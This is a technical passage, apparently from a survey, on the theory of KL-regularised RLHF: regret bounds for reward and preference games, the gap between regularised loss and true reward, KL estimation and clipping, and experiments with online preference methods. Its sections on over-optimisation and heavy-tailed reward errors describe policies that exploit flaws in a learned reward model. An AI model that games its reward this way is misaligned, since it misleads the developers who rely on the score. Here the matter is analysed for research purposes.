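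No policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time if it is at least as close to $\pi_0$. A policy further from $\pi_0$ can, but its advantage is never larger than its extra KL penalty.

With the opponent fixed at $\pi^*$, finding the best reply is an ordinary regularised problem in which the reward of a response is its win rate against $\pi^*$. The equilibrium is therefore a Gibbs policy:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta P^*(a,\pi^*)}}{Z}.$$

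In the cycle example, a very weak penalty leads to a policy that gives each response about a third of the time, whatever $\pi_0$ favours. Each response then wins half its comparisons against the policy, so changing the mixture gains nothing.

Since $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, the formula does not give it directly. Wu and colleagues compute it by repeatedly substituting the current policy into the right-hand side. This converged in their experiments at $\eta$ = 1, 2 and 3, but it can fail for larger $\eta$. In the cycle with a uniform $\pi_0$, each substitution multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by about $0.096\eta$, so the policy spirals away from the equilibrium once $\eta$ exceeds about 10.4. Moving the policy only part of the way at each step restores convergence. The regret theorems assume an oracle that returns the exact equilibrium for any preference function.

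The same $\eta$ also means a stronger penalty here than with rewards. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives two responses equally often and the better one wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1 under Bradley–Terry. Their win rates against any policy differ by 0.23. At $\eta=10$ the equilibrium gives the better response 91% of the time, compared with over 99.99% under the reward objective. Ye and colleagues note that replacing the win probability with its log-odds would recover the reward problem exactly.

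### Regret against the best response

Let $\hat\pi$ be the learner's policy and $\tilde\pi$ its *best response*, the policy that minimises $J(\hat\pi,\cdot)$ under people's true preferences. The loss in each round is $\frac12-J(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi)$, and regret is the sum of these losses. The loss measures how badly $\hat\pi$ could do against a penalised opponent chosen with full knowledge of those preferences, though the learner never trains against this opponent.

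The best response is a Gibbs policy too, proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\eta P^*(\hat\pi,a)}$. From this form Wang and colleagues derive a counterpart of the earlier loss identity:

$$\tfrac12-J(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi)=\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\tilde\pi).$$

In the cycle with a uniform $\pi_0$ and $\eta=10$, the best response to a policy that always outputs A is to output C 82% of the time, and the policy's loss is 0.187. The equilibrium outputs each response a third of the time and has zero loss.

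When a prompt has only two responses, preferences cannot form a cycle, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy to play against any policy the learner chooses. The game then becomes an ordinary regularised problem with win rates as rewards. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues comes from problems of this kind, so it also applies here, up to constants.

### The first guarantees

Ye and colleagues proved the first guarantees for this game, at the rates usual for learning without a penalty. Their offline algorithm keeps every candidate preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the maximum likelihood estimate. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over these candidates and all opponents. Its loss after $n$ comparisons is at most

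$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $N$ now counts candidate preference functions. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover $\pi^*$ paired with every possible opponent, a stronger demand than covering $\pi^*$ alone. Ye and colleagues doubt that real data meet it. When they considered using responses from one Gemma model with 7 billion parameters to train another with 2 billion, the average KL divergence between the two models was about 456.

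Their online algorithm resembles online GSHF, and its main policy is the equilibrium of the fitted preference function. It needs about $2d$ batches and $72\,d^2\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in total, up to smaller logarithmic terms, where $d$ is a version of the eluder dimension for preference functions.

In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, three rounds of a simplified online version produced a policy that beat its offline counterpart 78% of the time. The same preference model supplied the labels and judged the results, although the online policy also did better when GPT-4 judged it on other prompts. Ye and colleagues did not test an online reward-based method, so the experiment is better evidence for collecting new comparisons than for dropping the reward function.

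Wu and colleagues obtained the first logarithmic regret for general preferences in October 2025. They used greedy sampling, as in their Bradley–Terry result, with the equilibrium of the fitted preference function as the current policy and $\pi_0$ as the source of the second response. With the constants from the appendix, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le4\eta e^{3\eta}\big(1+4\eta^2e^{6\eta}\big)\,d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

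The theorem in the main text shows only a factor of $e^\eta$, but at $\eta=1$ the full factor multiplying $d$ is about 130,000. Almost all of that comes from the term proportional to $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$.

For a fixed dataset whose responses all come from $\pi_0$, $8\eta(e^{2\eta}+4\eta^2e^{8\eta})\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ comparisons are provably enough. This improved the rate of Ye and colleagues from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$.

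### The mismatch between a policy and its best response

The large exponential comes from a single step, in which Wu and colleagues compare $\hat\pi$ with the best reply to $\tilde\pi$ so that they can use the squared-error lemma. The best reply is the Gibbs policy for the reward $P^*(a,\tilde\pi)$, and $\hat\pi$ is the Gibbs policy for $\hat P(a,\hat\pi)$, where $\hat P$ is the fitted preference function. The two rewards therefore differ in both the preference function and the opponent.

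Labels directly reduce the error in the preference function. To handle the change of opponent, Wu and colleagues bound how far apart $\hat\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ can be. Their proof repeatedly converts averages under one policy into averages under another. Each conversion introduces a factor of up to $e^\eta$, and the proof then squares the result.

Wang and colleagues gave a shorter argument in September 2026. By their identity, the distance between $\hat\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ equals the loss, apart from the factor $1/\eta$, so it needs no separate bound. For one prompt, let $G$ be the loss and $e(a,a')=P^*(a,a')-\hat P(a,a')$ the prediction error.

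1. Under $\hat P$, the policy $\hat\pi$ is a best response to itself. Comparing it with $\tilde\pi$ under both preference functions gives
$$G\le\sum_{a'}\big(\hat\pi(a')-\tilde\pi(a')\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[e(a,a')].$$
The average error of $\hat\pi$ against itself drops out, because every preference function gives a policy a win rate of 1/2 against itself.
2. A small loss forces the two policies together. Since both are Gibbs policies, the identity implies
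$$\sum_a\frac{(\hat\pi(a)-\tilde\pi(a))^2}{\pi_0(a)}\le2\eta e^\eta G.$$
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines the two statements:
$$G\le\sqrt{2\eta e^\eta G}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi,\,a'\sim\pi_0}[e(a,a')^2]}.$$
4. Dividing by $\sqrt G$ and squaring gives
$$G\le2\eta e^\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi,\,a'\sim\pi_0}[e(a,a')^2].$$

The last average is over exactly the pairs that people compare under greedy sampling. Using the eluder dimension to bound the sum over rounds gives regret of order $\eta e^\eta d\log(NT/\delta)$. At $\eta=1$, the leading constant is about 26 instead of 130,000. The same inequality would also remove the $e^{8\eta}$ term from the offline result of Wu and colleagues.

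Wang and colleagues can also remove the eluder dimension, by averaging over past policies as in their Bradley–Terry proof. The result is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\Big(\eta e^{3\eta}\log T\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\Big).$$

Keeping $\pi_0$ loses at most $\eta/8$ per round in this game as well. With $\eta=1$, $\log N=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound improves on that guarantee after about three million rounds.

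The factor $e^\eta$ in step 2 remains because the second response comes from $\pi_0$. A variant called GP-UCB chooses the second response by its uncertainty, as BT-UCB does. Its regret has no exponential dependence on $\eta$ and is at most of order $\min(\eta d, \sqrt{dT})$, up to logarithms. Searching for that response is again infeasible for text.

### A bilinear model of cyclic preferences

Another way to avoid the exponential is to assume more about the preferences and the data. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, by Lee, Hong and colleagues, gives each response a list of $d$ known features $\phi(a)$, of length at most 1, and models preferences as

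$$P^*(a,a')=\sigma\big(\phi(a)^\top\Theta\,\phi(a')\big).$$

The unknown matrix $\Theta$ is *skew-symmetric* ($\Theta^\top=-\Theta$), so swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the score, and a response ties with itself. The matrix also has low rank, at most $2r$, so only a few combinations of features affect the score.

Two features are enough for the cycle. Place A, B and C 120° apart on a circle of radius 1 and let

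$$\Theta=s\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is then $s$ times the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. With $s=0.8$, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The same matrix gives the Bradley–Terry model when $s=1$ and the features are $(r(a),1)$, because the score is then $r(a)-r(a')$, up to a rescaling that keeps the feature vectors short.

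Lee and colleagues also assume *feature diversity*, which means that the learner has an exploration policy $\rho$ whose responses vary in every feature direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ is at least some $C_{\min}>0$. This eigenvalue can be at most $1/d$. In the cycle example, giving each response equally often achieves the maximum of 1/2. For a language model, they suggest sampling from several models or at different temperatures, but these samples need not cover every direction in a network's feature space.

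Their squared-error bound, published seven months before the proof of Wang and colleagues, follows a similar argument without using the Gibbs form. Let $E$ be the error in the estimate of $\Theta$. Skew-symmetry makes the first-order error vanish when $\hat\pi$ faces itself, so against $\tilde\pi$ it is at most proportional to the distance between the two policies. If the penalty is strongly convex, the square of this distance is at most a constant times $\eta$ times the loss. (The printed lemma omits the square, but the proof uses it.) Solving the resulting inequality for the loss gives, under the KL penalty,

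$$\tfrac12-J(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi)\le\Big(\frac\eta8+\frac14\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\|E\,\phi(a)\|^2.$$

Replacing KL with another strongly convex penalty, such as the chi-squared divergence, changes only the constant in the regret bound. Logarithmic regret in the preference game therefore doesn't require KL specifically, much as Wu and colleagues found for $f$-divergences in the setting with rewards.

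The length $\|E\phi(a)\|$ bounds the error against any opposing response, so the proof never converts an average under $\pi_0$ into one under another policy. This removes the exponential in $\eta$, but the estimate then has to be accurate in every feature direction. Greedy sampling achieves this by taking the second response from $\rho$ instead of $\pi_0$. Its regret is of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\eta d^4}{\kappa\,C_{\min}}\log^2T,\;\;\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{\kappa\,C_{\min}}}\sqrt T\log T\Big\},$$

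where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible scores. The factor $1/\kappa$ is still exponential in the range of scores. Since $1/C_{\min}$ is at least $d$, the first bound grows at least like $d^5$. With $d=10$ and $\eta=1$, both bounds exceed a million after a million rounds, even before the constants and $1/\kappa$, so they guarantee nothing at that point.

A second algorithm uses the low rank. It draws both responses from $\rho$ for $T_0$ rounds, fits a low-rank matrix, and plays the resulting equilibrium policy in every later round. Ignoring $\kappa$ and logarithms, the loss in each later round is about $\eta r/(C_{\min}^4T_0)$. Choosing $T_0$ to balance the total of these losses against the regret from exploring gives total regret of order $\sqrt{\eta rT}/C_{\min}^2$. This bound depends on the dimension $d$ implicitly, because $1/C_{\min}^2$ is at least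 $d^2$.

### Games with several steps

In a *Markov game*, the two players act over several steps, and their actions affect which state comes next. A conversation with several turns can have this form. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends logarithmic regret to this setting. According to Lee and colleagues, the paper assumes payoffs that are linear in features of each pair of actions, and its results also cover the change from logarithmic to square-root regret as the penalty weakens.

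Lee and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Zhang and co-authors on KL-regularised zero-sum games with fixed datasets. It shows that fitting the payoffs by least squares and playing the resulting equilibrium achieves fast rates without pessimism. The proof relies on the Gibbs form of the best response, and whether the result holds for other strongly convex penalties is an open question.

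## What low regularised regret says about a real model

The regret bounds measure a policy by $J$, which includes the KL penalty, but people who use the model judge only its responses. Low regularised regret guarantees something about the quality of those responses only after we remove the penalty from the comparison, and only if the assumptions about the reward hold.

### From regularised loss to true reward

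For one prompt, let $a^*$ be the response with the highest true reward, and let $L=\log(1/\pi_0(a^*))$. A policy that always gives $a^*$ has a KL divergence of $L$ from $\pi_0$, so its objective value is $r^*(a^*)-L/\eta$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ does at least as well. The expected reward of any policy $\pi$ is at least $J(\pi)$, since the penalty is never negative. Combining the two facts gives

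$$r^*(a^*)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\;\le\;\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}_{\text{regularised loss}}+\frac{L}{\eta}.$$

More labels reduce only the first term. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives the best response with probability $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$. Probabilities this small are normal for text. A 100-token response has this probability if $\pi_0$ gives each token a probability of about 37%. The second term is then 10 at $\eta=10$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the inequality guarantees nothing, even when the first term is zero.

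To bring the gap down to $\varepsilon$, we can allow $\varepsilon/2$ for each term. The second term requires $\eta=2L/\varepsilon$. At the best possible rate, reaching a regularised loss of $\varepsilon/2$ takes about $2\eta\log N/\varepsilon$ labels, which is now

$$\frac{4L\log N}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of labels again grows at the classical $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate, with an extra factor of $L$. For the response with probability $e^{-100}$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner needs $\eta=2{,}000$ and about $40{,}000\log N$ labels. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, it needs $\eta=20{,}000$ and a hundred times as many labels. The first stage of the two-stage method needs about $\eta^2D^2\log N$ labels. When $\eta$ depends on $\varepsilon$, this number also grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of staying fixed.

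Tightening the inequality would not remove the need for a large $\eta$. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability $e^{-100}$ under the reference policy, and every other response has reward 0.8. At $\eta=500$, the optimal policy gives the best response half the time. At $\eta=400$, it gives that response about twice in a billion draws, so a learner with zero regularised regret still falls short of the best reward by about 0.2.

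Comparing a model with the single best text is a strict test, though. The same argument works for any set of good responses, with $L=\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the total probability of the set under $\pi_0$. The comparison is then with the average reward of the set. If one response in 1,000 is excellent, $L$ is only 6.9, and $\varepsilon=0.1$ requires $\eta\approx138$ and about $2{,}800\log N$ labels. The guarantee is much more useful for finding good answers that $\pi_0$ occasionally produces than for finding a particular answer that it almost never does.

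The same conversion works for regret over many rounds. Adding $L/\eta$ per round to the KL-UCB bound, and ignoring constants, limits the total shortfall in true reward to

$$\eta\,d\log(NT/\delta)+\frac{TL}{\eta}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ grows like $\sqrt T$ and makes the total $2\sqrt{TLd\log(NT/\delta)}$. With $L=100$, $d=50$ and $\log(NT/\delta)=50$, this falls to 0.1 per round after 100 million rounds. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret, and note that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ lower bound still applies to methods judged by reward alone.

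Bounds that are exponential in $\eta$ become too large to be useful after the conversion. For greedy sampling, reducing $L/\eta$ to 0.1 in this example requires $\eta=1{,}000$, which introduces a factor of $e^{2{,}000}$ into the regret bound.

### Whether the penalty belongs in the goal

The regret bounds need no conversion if $J$ is what the developer really wants, as Xiong and colleagues argued when they put the penalty into the objective. On this view, the reward leaves out much of what people value and $\pi_0$ supplies the rest. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which $\pi_0$ produces several clusters of points in the plane and people prefer points further to the right. If the clusters are Gaussian, the Gibbs policy moves each one to the right by $\eta$ times its variance and gives more weight to those that were already on the right. Under a strong penalty, the result still looks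 like the original. As the penalty weakens, the points move right without limit.

The theory fits awkwardly with the other view, that the penalty only guards against errors in the learned reward. The $J$ in the regret theorems contains the true reward, which has no errors to guard against, yet it still penalises a policy for moving to better responses. A learner that used the penalty only for protection should relax it as its reward estimate improves. Its target would then be the true reward alone, and the slower rate would apply again.

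Whether the penalty is part of the goal seems to depend on the task. It is hard to defend as part of the goal when people or programs can check the whole answer, because a correct proof is just as good even if it is unlike anything $\pi_0$ would write. In the style tasks of Ziegler and his co-authors, by contrast, the penalty was part of the goal.

Developers mostly seem to treat the penalty as a safeguard. Xie and colleagues say that developers usually tune its weight for each application. Even Xiong and colleagues chose among their DPO checkpoints by reward alone.

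Some training schemes also weaken the penalty without changing its stated weight. Xiong and colleagues contrast their method, which always measures distance from $\pi_0$, with a similar one that measures it from the previous round's policy. If every round uses the same reward, each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{\eta r}$, so after $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_0e^{k\eta r}$. Ten rounds at $\eta=10$ produce the same policy as one round at $\eta=100$.

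The KL penalty remains common in published methods. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write that most RLHF algorithms use one, and Ji and colleagues describe such objectives as widely used for fine-tuning language models. These statements do not establish whether the companies with the strongest current models still use the penalty, or at what weight. The logarithmic bounds on $J$ do not apply to a model trained without it.

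### When the true reward is outside the class

The KL-UCB bound assumes *realisability*, meaning that the true reward function is one of the learner's candidates. In the extension by Hong and colleagues, where the best candidate may be wrong by up to $\zeta$ on any prompt and response, regret is of order

$$\eta\big(d\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\big).$$

In tasks with $H$ steps, each with a reward of at most 1, the misspecification term becomes $\eta H^3T\zeta^2$. For a five-turn conversation, the term is 125 times as large as for a single turn.

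It is now harder to approach the best true reward, because weakening the penalty reduces $L/\eta$ but increases $\eta\zeta^2$. Ignoring constants, the best balance leaves a shortfall of $2\zeta\sqrt L$ per round however long the learner runs, which is 0.2 when $L=100$ and $\zeta=0.01$. The bound probably overstates the loss in this range, since the Gibbs policy of the best candidate can lose at most $2\zeta$, or 0.02, in $J$ for any $\eta$.

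A greater difficulty is that $\zeta$ is a worst case over all texts. A reward model may be accurate on ordinary responses and still give a high score to some strange string of tokens. If $\zeta$ is close to 1, the bound is about $\eta$ per round, while keeping the original model loses at most $\eta/8$. Ignoring constants, the bound improves on that only when $\zeta$ is below about 0.35.

For developers who do not know $\zeta$, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several guesses and using a standard procedure to select among them, but their theorems cover only a known $\zeta$. The selection procedure would add its own regret, and the total would stay logarithmic in the realisable case only if that added regret were also logarithmic. Hong and colleagues leave for future work the cases of comparison feedback and of errors measured only on responses that the policy gives.

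### Estimating and clipping the penalty

The theorems also assume the learner uses the exact KL divergence. In training, developers usually estimate it from the log-ratios $\ell=\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}$ of sampled responses. A few responses can have very large log-ratios, so developers often clip $\ell$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

Tang and colleagues bound how far the objective that a developer measures can be from the true $J$ of the same policy. Suppose the developer samples $k$ responses to each of $n$ prompts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

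$$\Big(1+\frac{2\tau}{\eta}\Big)\alpha+C_\chi\sqrt{M}+\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,0)\big],\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nk}}.$$

The first term comes from sampling. With 1,000 prompts, four responses per prompt and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ is about 0.07. At $\eta=10$ and $\tau=20$, the term is then 0.35, which is large for rewards between 0 and 1.

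The second term is the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound that motivates $\chi^2$-preference optimisation. Here $M$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and $C_\chi=\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. In the earlier example with responses A, B and AB, $C_\chi$ is about 6 for the optimal policy at $\eta=10$. A typical reward error of 0.1 on the training distribution can therefore become an error of 0.6 in the policy's measured value.

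This second term is proportional to the reward error, not its square. This does not contradict the squared-error formula, because the formula compares two policies under the true reward, while Tang and colleagues compare two measurements of one policy. In the example with three responses, underestimating the third reward by 0.2 gives the learner a regret of only 0.0099, but its estimate of its own policy's value is off by 0.086. A developer can therefore have a nearly optimal policy and a poor estimate of its value.

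The third term is the effect of clipping, and it does not shrink with more samples. Tang and colleagues balance it against the sampling term by choosing $\tau$ so that a fraction $2\alpha$ of the log-ratios have absolute value greater than $\tau$. This clips 14% of them in the example above, and about 2% with 100,000 prompts and one response each.

Clipping during training can do more harm than adding an error to a measurement, because it limits the penalty on any response. Let $\eta=10$ and $\tau=5$, so that no penalty exceeds 0.5. Suppose again that a response with probability $e^{-100}$ under the original model has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. A policy that always writes this response has $J=-9$, compared with 0 for the original model. With the clipped penalty, it scores 0.5 and beats the original model. The policy that maximises the clipped objective is not the Gibbs policy,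 so the exact formula for the loss and the regret bounds built on it do not apply.

### Over-optimisation and heavy tails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against a fixed, imperfect reward model and judged them with a stronger one that stood in for people. According to Xiong and colleagues, both scores rise at first because the policy still writes the kind of text on which the first model was trained. As training continues, the policy moves to text that the first model's training data did not cover, and the two scores diverge. Huang and colleagues designed their method to prevent this over-optimisation.

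Online learning can correct overestimated rewards with new comparisons. With a fixed reward model, those errors remain, and the KL penalty is the main protection against them. How well the penalty works depends on how common large errors are.

Suppose the error $X$ in the learned reward exceeds $t$ on a fraction $1/t^2$ of responses from the original model $\pi_0$, for every $t\ge1$. Consider a policy that behaves like $\pi_0$ 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes one of the responses whose error exceeds a million. These make up one in a trillion of $\pi_0$'s responses, so the KL divergence is about 0.02, as in the earlier example with these probabilities, and the penalty at $\eta=10$ is about 0.002. The average learned reward rises by about 2,000, but the true reward, if it lies between 0 and 1, changes by at most 0.001. Moving to even rarer responses raises the learned reward further and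 barely increases the penalty, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors lead to this failure, with some policies earning arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the original model. With light-tailed errors, the optimal policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens. To see where the difference comes from, suppose errors have an exponential tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$. Giving such responses with probability $p$ raises the learned reward by about $pt$ and the KL divergence by up to $pt$. Extreme errors then add no more reward per unit of KL divergence than moderate ones, and a penalty with $\eta$ below 1 outweighs the gain.

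Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about the models they measured. They caution that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in real applications.

Heavy-tailed errors break two assumptions of the regret theorems. The first is that rewards are bounded, which limits the size of any error. The second is realisability, under which the errors disappear with enough informative labels. The extension by Hong and colleagues still requires a finite $\zeta$, and they name heavy-tailed reward errors as an open problem.

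Limiting the learned reward to values between 0 and 1 rules out an unbounded objective, but a policy can still fail badly. Suppose a set of worthless texts has total probability $e^{-50}$ under $\pi_0$, and the reward model wrongly gives them all a reward of 1. Every other response has reward 0.4, which the model estimates correctly. At $\eta=50$, the Gibbs policy produces a worthless text about twice in a billion draws. Halving the penalty weight, which raises $\eta$ to 100, makes it produce one 99.995% of the time. Both values of $\eta$ are in InstructGPT's range, subject to the earlier caveat about reward scale.

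### Testing the algorithms on language models

Xiong and colleagues ran their controlled experiment on Open-LLaMA-3B, using prompts from Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful assistants. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, supplied the labels in place of people and later scored the results. The penalty weight was 0.1, or $\eta=10$.

The offline methods used 77,000 labelled pairs. Hybrid GSHF started with 25,000 of them and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds, so all the preference methods had the same number of labels. One baseline was ordinary DPO. Another was RSO, which fits a reward model to the pairs, uses rejection sampling to generate new responses, and runs DPO on those. Multi-step RSO repeats this along the chain of intermediate policies described earlier. The supervised model trained only on preferred responses.

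| Method | UltraRM reward, similar prompts | UltraRM reward, other prompts | GPT-4 score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 0.50 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid GSHF | 2.67 | 2.46 | 0.65 |

The GPT-4 score counts a tie as half a win and comes from 100 similar prompts. Its standard error is about 0.03 to 0.04, so hybrid GSHF clearly beat DPO, but RSO may not have beaten it. The evidence is weaker on the other prompts, because the paper reports a score of 0.59 for hybrid GSHF but the wins and ties it lists add up to only 0.52.

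The result supports collecting comparisons during training, but less strongly than the ranking suggests. Multi-step RSO used no new labels, yet its reward exceeded DPO's by 0.44, compared with 0.52 for hybrid GSHF. Most of hybrid GSHF's gain could therefore come from generating fresh responses and training in stages. Its average response length also grew from 161 in the first round to 263 in the third, which Xiong and colleagues suggest may explain part of its rising reward. The final average was 241 for DPO and 275 for RSO.

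The experiment does not test the uncertainty-seeking enhancer, because hybrid GSHF takes the second response from the original model. In a larger test with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, Xiong and colleagues used best-of-8 sampling to make the responses differ. They evaluated the model on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own answers. After three rounds the win rate was 30.49%, or 24.17% after correcting for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The model outperformed offline DPO and a method that repeatedly fine-tunes on best-of-n responses.

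The paper's headline figure of 34.79% is also length-corrected, but it comes from a different training run that used a stronger reward model, a heavily filtered set of prompts and additional prompts written by ChatGPT. The ten-point difference between the two results therefore cannot be attributed to the learning algorithm.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO's exploration term more directly. In the May 2024 version of their paper, they trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with and without the term, using the same starting model, prompts and preference model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

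| Round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO's win rates were 2.0 and 2.3 points higher. Xie and colleagues caution that changing only the random seed can shift these rates by 3 to 4 points, so the experiment cannot show that the exploration term helped. XPO also scored 75.97 on school maths problems, compared with 72.93 for DPO and 73.46 for the starting model. Another model, trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt instead of on two responses, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 but only 23.1 on Arena-Hard. The ICLR 2025 version of the paper omits the experiments and describes its focus as purely theoretical. The later comparison by Chen and colleagues also found only a small advantage for XPO.

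*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) also reports gains from a different exploration bonus, based on estimated counts of how often similar responses have appeared. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.19% to 27.21% for Zephyr and from 33.17% to 35.54% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The paper presents these results as verification of its theory, but the rate of learning can't be inferred from a higher final win rate.

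None of these experiments measures how regret grows with the number of labels. They compare finished models, or the models after each of three rounds, and a benchmark win rate is a poor substitute for $J$. If each round adds the same number of labels, a shortfall that shrinks like $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt n$ should produce a smaller improvement each round. XPO's win rate instead rose by 2.5 points in the second round and 4.7 in the third.

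Using a reward model in place of people would make a proper test possible, because the experimenter could calculate $J$ for any trained policy. The test does not require the optimal value of $J$, which is unknown. Suppose an experimenter trains separate models on 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 comparisons at the same $\eta$, with several random seeds for each size. Each doubling of the data would improve $J$ by half as much as the previous doubling if the loss shrinks like $1/n$, and by about 71% as much if it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The experimenter could tell these rates apart only if imperfect optimisation and random seeds changed $J$ by less than these improvements, and the XPO results suggest that a few training runs would not be enough.
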